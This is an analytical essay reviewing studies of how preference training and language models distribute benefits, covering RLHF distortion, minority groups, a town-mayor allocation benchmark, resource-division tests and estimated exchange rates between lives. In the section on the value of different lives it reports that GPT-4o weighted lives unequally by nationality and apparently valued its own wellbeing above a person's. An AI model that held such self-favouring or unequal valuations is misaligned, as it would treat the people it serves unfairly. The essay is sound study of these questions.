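Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about government benefits. Ten of them live on benefits, and each gets 1 unit more wellbeing from a detailed answer than from a short one. The other 90 are just curious, and each gets 0.05 units more from the short answer. The detailed answer adds 10 units in total and the short one 4.5. With β at 5, the ten choose the detailed answer 99 per cent of the time, and the 90 choose the short one 56 per cent of the time. If each person makes one comparison, the short answer wins about 51 of the 100 comparisons. The reward model so ranks the short answer first, and training steers the chatbot towards it, although it adds less than half as much wellbeing.

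The ten have 20 times as much at stake as the others, but their choices are only eight times as far from an even split. Nobody can choose an answer more than 100 per cent of the time, so choice rates understate very strong preferences. Diminishing returns normally help the poor when wellbeing is summed, but this kind works against whoever has most to gain.

Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average wellbeing divided by the average that the trained model delivers. In the chatbot example it is 2.2. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. The worst case for RLHF is at least about β when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β if developers also limit how far the model may move from its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do at least as well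 in comparisons as any rival within the same limit, guarantees a distortion of no more than about β/2.

These worst cases were constructed for the proofs, so the loss in real products may be far smaller. Gölz and colleagues also put everyone's wellbeing on a common scale from 0 to 1, which sidesteps the problem of comparing wellbeing between people. Still, they show that averaging, usually criticised for neglecting minorities, can fail even the average user.

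### What happens to the minority

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on minorities with models that are now several generations old. They first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on preferences about text based on film reviews. The majority, whose preferences made up 80 per cent of the data, preferred positive text, and the minority preferred short text. The trained model wrote positive text that was longer than the minority wanted.

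They then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users, and varied the ratio between two groups with different preferences. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
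| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss, which would get 50 per cent right, because it tended to predict that the minority wanted what the majority wanted. A developer who checked accuracy on a representative sample of users would miss this problem, because overall accuracy was 69 per cent at both ends of the table.

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy sorts users into groups by their comparisons, fits a reward model to each group, and then repeatedly improves the language model for whichever group currently scores lowest. With a single reward model trained at a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, the minority's win rate against the untrained model was 45 or 46 per cent in three datasets. With the remedy it was 56 to 60 per cent, and the majority's win rate also rose slightly. GPT-4 also judged these results, on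 only 50 prompts, so the majority's small gains could be noise, but the minority gained at least ten percentage points in each dataset.

The remedy applies maximin to groups, so it no longer maximises total wellbeing. A group of three people would count as much as a group of three million, and someone has to decide how many groups there are.

### Filling in what people leave out

Averaging also happens after training. When users leave details out of a request, a model has to guess them, and the safest guess is what most people want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model this in *When to Ask a Question*, where each user has a list of yes-or-no preferences. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each user differs from their group on some items. The system can ask about an item before it answers, but each question reduces the user's benefit by as much as satisfying one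 preference adds.

The table shows results from their model for users who have ten preferences and differ from their group's taste on 10 per cent of items. Each score is the number of preferences satisfied minus a penalty for asking questions.

| Minority's share of users | Questions | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
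| 5% | 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| 5% | 2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.1 |

When the minority is 30 per cent of users, a system that maximises the average asks one question, and both groups end up equally well off. When the minority is 5 per cent, the system asks nothing, because any questions would burden the other users more than they would help the minority in total. Minority users then get one of the ten things they want. A planner who dislikes inequality would ask more, as Park and colleagues also conclude. The minority loses little if the preferences concern holiday plans, but the same calculation applies to advice about debt or medicine, where they could lose more.

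### Twenty models as mayor

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) told 20 models that each was the mayor of a small town and should hand out work "fairly and efficiently". The models date from March to September 2025, so all are at least a year old.

The town has 12 members, played by smaller language models of varying ability. In each of 63 runs, the mayor assigns them 50 questions that require research or mathematics. A member receives a commission for every attempt, right or wrong, and the mayor can pass a failed question to another member. After each assignment, the mayor sees every member's record and the current Gini coefficient.

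Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. Fairness is one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member has received. Shi and colleagues multiply the two to get an overall score. The table shows five of the models and three simple rules.

| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
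| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Member with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| One of the members with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

If a mayor divides all the tasks equally among some members and gives the rest none, the fairness score is the share of members who get work. GPT-5 scored 0.415, the lowest of the 20 models, which is about as unequal as sharing the work equally among five of 12 members. Kimi-K2 scored highest, at 0.637, which corresponds to between seven and eight members.

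Every model handed out work less equally than random choice would, and the town gained little from it. The rule that favours members with the best returns was 76 per cent more efficient than Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model. Grok 4 was barely more efficient than random choice. The rule for equality and the rule for efficiency both scored higher overall than all 20 models.

Some of the inequality came from trusting members' results on standard tests, which the mayor receives at the start. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave a member had a correlation of 0.88 with those results but only 0.26 with the member's actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest overall score of the 20, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76.

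### Whether "utilitarian" is the right word

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation. But a utilitarian maximises wellbeing, and their measure of efficiency is correct answers per unit of cost. It does not include how wellbeing changes with commissions, so it leaves out the mechanism behind Hendrycks's claim.

Adding such a curve can reverse the result. Suppose there are 96 tasks and a member's wellbeing is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of tasks they receive. If all 12 members get eight tasks each, total wellbeing is 26.4. If six members get 16 each and the others get none, the total is 17.0. A mayor who cared only about the members' total wellbeing would therefore spread the work evenly, which the supposedly utilitarian models did not do.

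A utilitarian mayor would also count what correct answers are worth to the rest of the town, and might accept some inequality to get more of them. The benchmark doesn't assign a value to this benefit, so it can't show whether any model struck the right balance. "Output-minded" describes the models better than "utilitarian", but even that overstates their focus on output, because they fell far short of the simple efficiency rule. The results show that a model can leave a wide gap between people even when it is told to be fair and given an up-to-date measure of inequality.

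Limits on how much the models could write made their allocations less equal. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it had to explain each choice in a single sentence. Shi and colleagues report that efficiency rose at the same time, but their detailed figures are mixed. The column headings for those figures seem to be wrong. If the first column is the Gini coefficient, as seems likely from its values, inequality rose for eight of nine models under the tightest limit, while efficiency rose for only five. An organisation that shortens a model's reasoning to save money could therefore get more unequal allocations without any gain in efficiency.

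Promising the mayor rewards in the instructions for an equal distribution, or threatening penalties for an unequal one, had the opposite effect. It raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models, about the same as giving work to one more of the 12 members. Efficiency fell by 7.3 points with rewards and 6.3 with threats. Appeals to evidence or to fairness as a value had less than half the effect. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most, with threats raising its fairness by 0.23 and lowering its efficiency by 17.9 points. How equally such a system distributes work therefore depends partly on who writes its instructions, and an operator could presumably use them to make the distribution less equal.

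### Dividing goods between people

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) compared how language models and people divide resources. They used ten small problems from a 2007 experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, in which people divided three to six goods, and sometimes money, among a few recipients. They tested four models from 2024, which were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. They asked each model to find the fairest division, and repeated every problem 100 times.

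In one problem, three people share three goods and five units of money. The table shows what each good is worth to each person.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Everyone ends up with 45 if each person gets the good with their own number and the second person also gets the money. Fifty-five per cent of the human participants proposed this allocation. It appeared in 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 per cent of Gemini's, and none of the other two models' answers.

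The equal division is worth 135 in total. The highest possible total is 140, which requires giving the third person two goods worth 95 together, the second person one worth 40, and the first person nothing except perhaps the money. This division has the higher total only because a unit of value counts the same whoever gets it. If wellbeing were the logarithm of these values, the equal division would total 11.4 and the 95–40–5 division 9.9. A maximiser would therefore prefer the unequal division if it added up value, and the equal one if it added up wellbeing.

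Across all ten problems, 31 per cent of people's answers had the smallest possible gap between recipients, compared with 6.5 to 8.5 per cent of the models' answers. The models chose a division with the highest total in 17 to 36 per cent of their answers, and people did so in 12 per cent. When Hosseini and Khanna changed the instruction to find a fair division, the models chose the highest total even more often. Because the totals do not include diminishing returns, these results are only weak evidence of how the models would treat total wellbeing.

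The models' divisions may also reflect poor arithmetic more than their attitude to equality. In their explanations, the models describe giving each good in turn to whoever values it most, which rarely leads to an equal result, and they often compare numbers wrongly. When the researchers instead gave them a list of divisions to choose from, GPT-4o chose the equal one in more than 60 per cent of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude did so in more than 70 per cent for all but one problem.

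Gemini and Llama did not improve in this way. When choosing from a list of unequal divisions with gaps ranging from 20 to 72 points, Gemini picked the widest gap 93 per cent of the time and Llama 73 per cent, while GPT-4o picked the narrowest 89 per cent of the time. Models from the same year therefore differed about as much as they could, and a finding about one doesn't carry over to the rest.

More recent models still differ from people, at least when judging their own share. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models questions about dividing treasure among four pirates, which 150 people had answered in an earlier study. In one question, the respondent gets items worth $73 from a treasure worth $236 to them, and says whether the share is acceptable. The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55 to 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the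 newest, did so 61 per cent of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters.

The models applied stricter standards than people did. They were much more likely to accept a share when no other pirate's looked better, and less likely to accept one that met only a weaker standard. Some people agreed to swaps that left them worse off but helped another pirate, which the models almost never did. A utilitarian would accept any such swap in which the other pirate gained more than the utilitarian lost. As participants, these models therefore behaved less like utilitarians than people did. That matters for AI systems that bargain for their owners, but it doesn't show how the models would divide things between other people.

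Han and colleagues then trained two of the models on the human answers. Both mostly learned to give the most common answer instead of reproducing the range of opinion, so the minority's views disappeared here as well.

### The value of different lives

A sum of wellbeing gives everyone equal weight. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues published *Utility Engineering*, which suggests that some language models value people's lives unequally. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and estimated the utility of each outcome from the choices. For each country they fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people. They used these curves to work out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another.

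GPT-4o, a 2024 model, weighted one Japanese life roughly the same as ten American lives. It also appeared to weight its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A system that used weights like these to divide resources would divide them very unequally. Suppose Dora and Emil gain equally from resources, but the system counts Emil's wellbeing a tenth as much as Dora's. On the logarithmic curve, Emil would get about 8 of the 90 units.

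The method can exaggerate such differences. The model must pick one of two outcomes and cannot answer that two lives are equal, so a slight but consistent lean looks like a preference. The curve then magnifies the lean. If two countries' curves have the same slope and one is higher by a fixed gap, the exchange rate is e^(gap / slope). A gap of 0.5 gives a rate of 1.6 when the slope is 1, but a rate of 12 when the slope is 0.2. A ratio of ten to one can therefore come from a small difference in utility if the model's utility rises only slowly with the number of lives.

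The logarithmic shape conflicts with utilitarianism. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1,000 lives saved to 2,000 adds only as much value as going from one to two, whereas a utilitarian would count each further life as much as the first. If the curve describes GPT-4o's choices correctly, the model was applying diminishing returns to lives, which a utilitarian would apply only to resources.

These choices also do not show how GPT-4o would distribute medicine, since a model's answers to abstract questions may not match its decisions in a detailed case. Developers have replaced GPT-4o with models trained on different data, so the exchange rates do not describe current models.

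### An experiment that would test the claim

As of October 2026, researchers do not appear to have published a study in which they told language models to maximise people's total wellbeing and then measured how equal the result was. The AI Economist and its successors used objectives that already favoured equality, and the mayors had instructions to be fair.

Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could give a model 90 units to divide between Dora and Emil, describe how each person's wellbeing depends on resources, and ask for the highest total. With logarithmic curves, the correct answers are known:

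| What the model learns about Emil | Units for Dora | Units for Emil |
|---|---|---|
| He gains as much as Dora | 45 | 45 |
| He gains half as much from every unit | 60 | 30 |
| He has an unavoidable cost of 20 units | 35 | 55 |
| Records show half of Dora's gain, and he is equally likely to gain less or to under-report | 51 | 39 |

In a second stage, the model would receive only people's incomes, without the curve relating income to wellbeing, and researchers could infer η from its choices. If it treated $100 for someone on $10,000 and $500 for someone on $100,000 as equally good, its η would be about 0.7, well below most estimates from human data. A model with an η near zero would send money wherever it raised total income most, so Hendrycks's mechanism would not operate.

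Researchers should compare an instruction to maximise wellbeing with instructions to maximise output or to be fair, and with no instruction at all. They should let models both write their own divisions and choose from a list, because the two methods gave such different results for GPT-4o and Claude. They should also report inequality of resources and of wellbeing separately. A model that gave Dora and Emil 45 units each in every row of the table would show no inequality of resources. But its divisions would not reflect the information it had about Emil, and in the third row it would leave him worse off than a system that maximised the total would.
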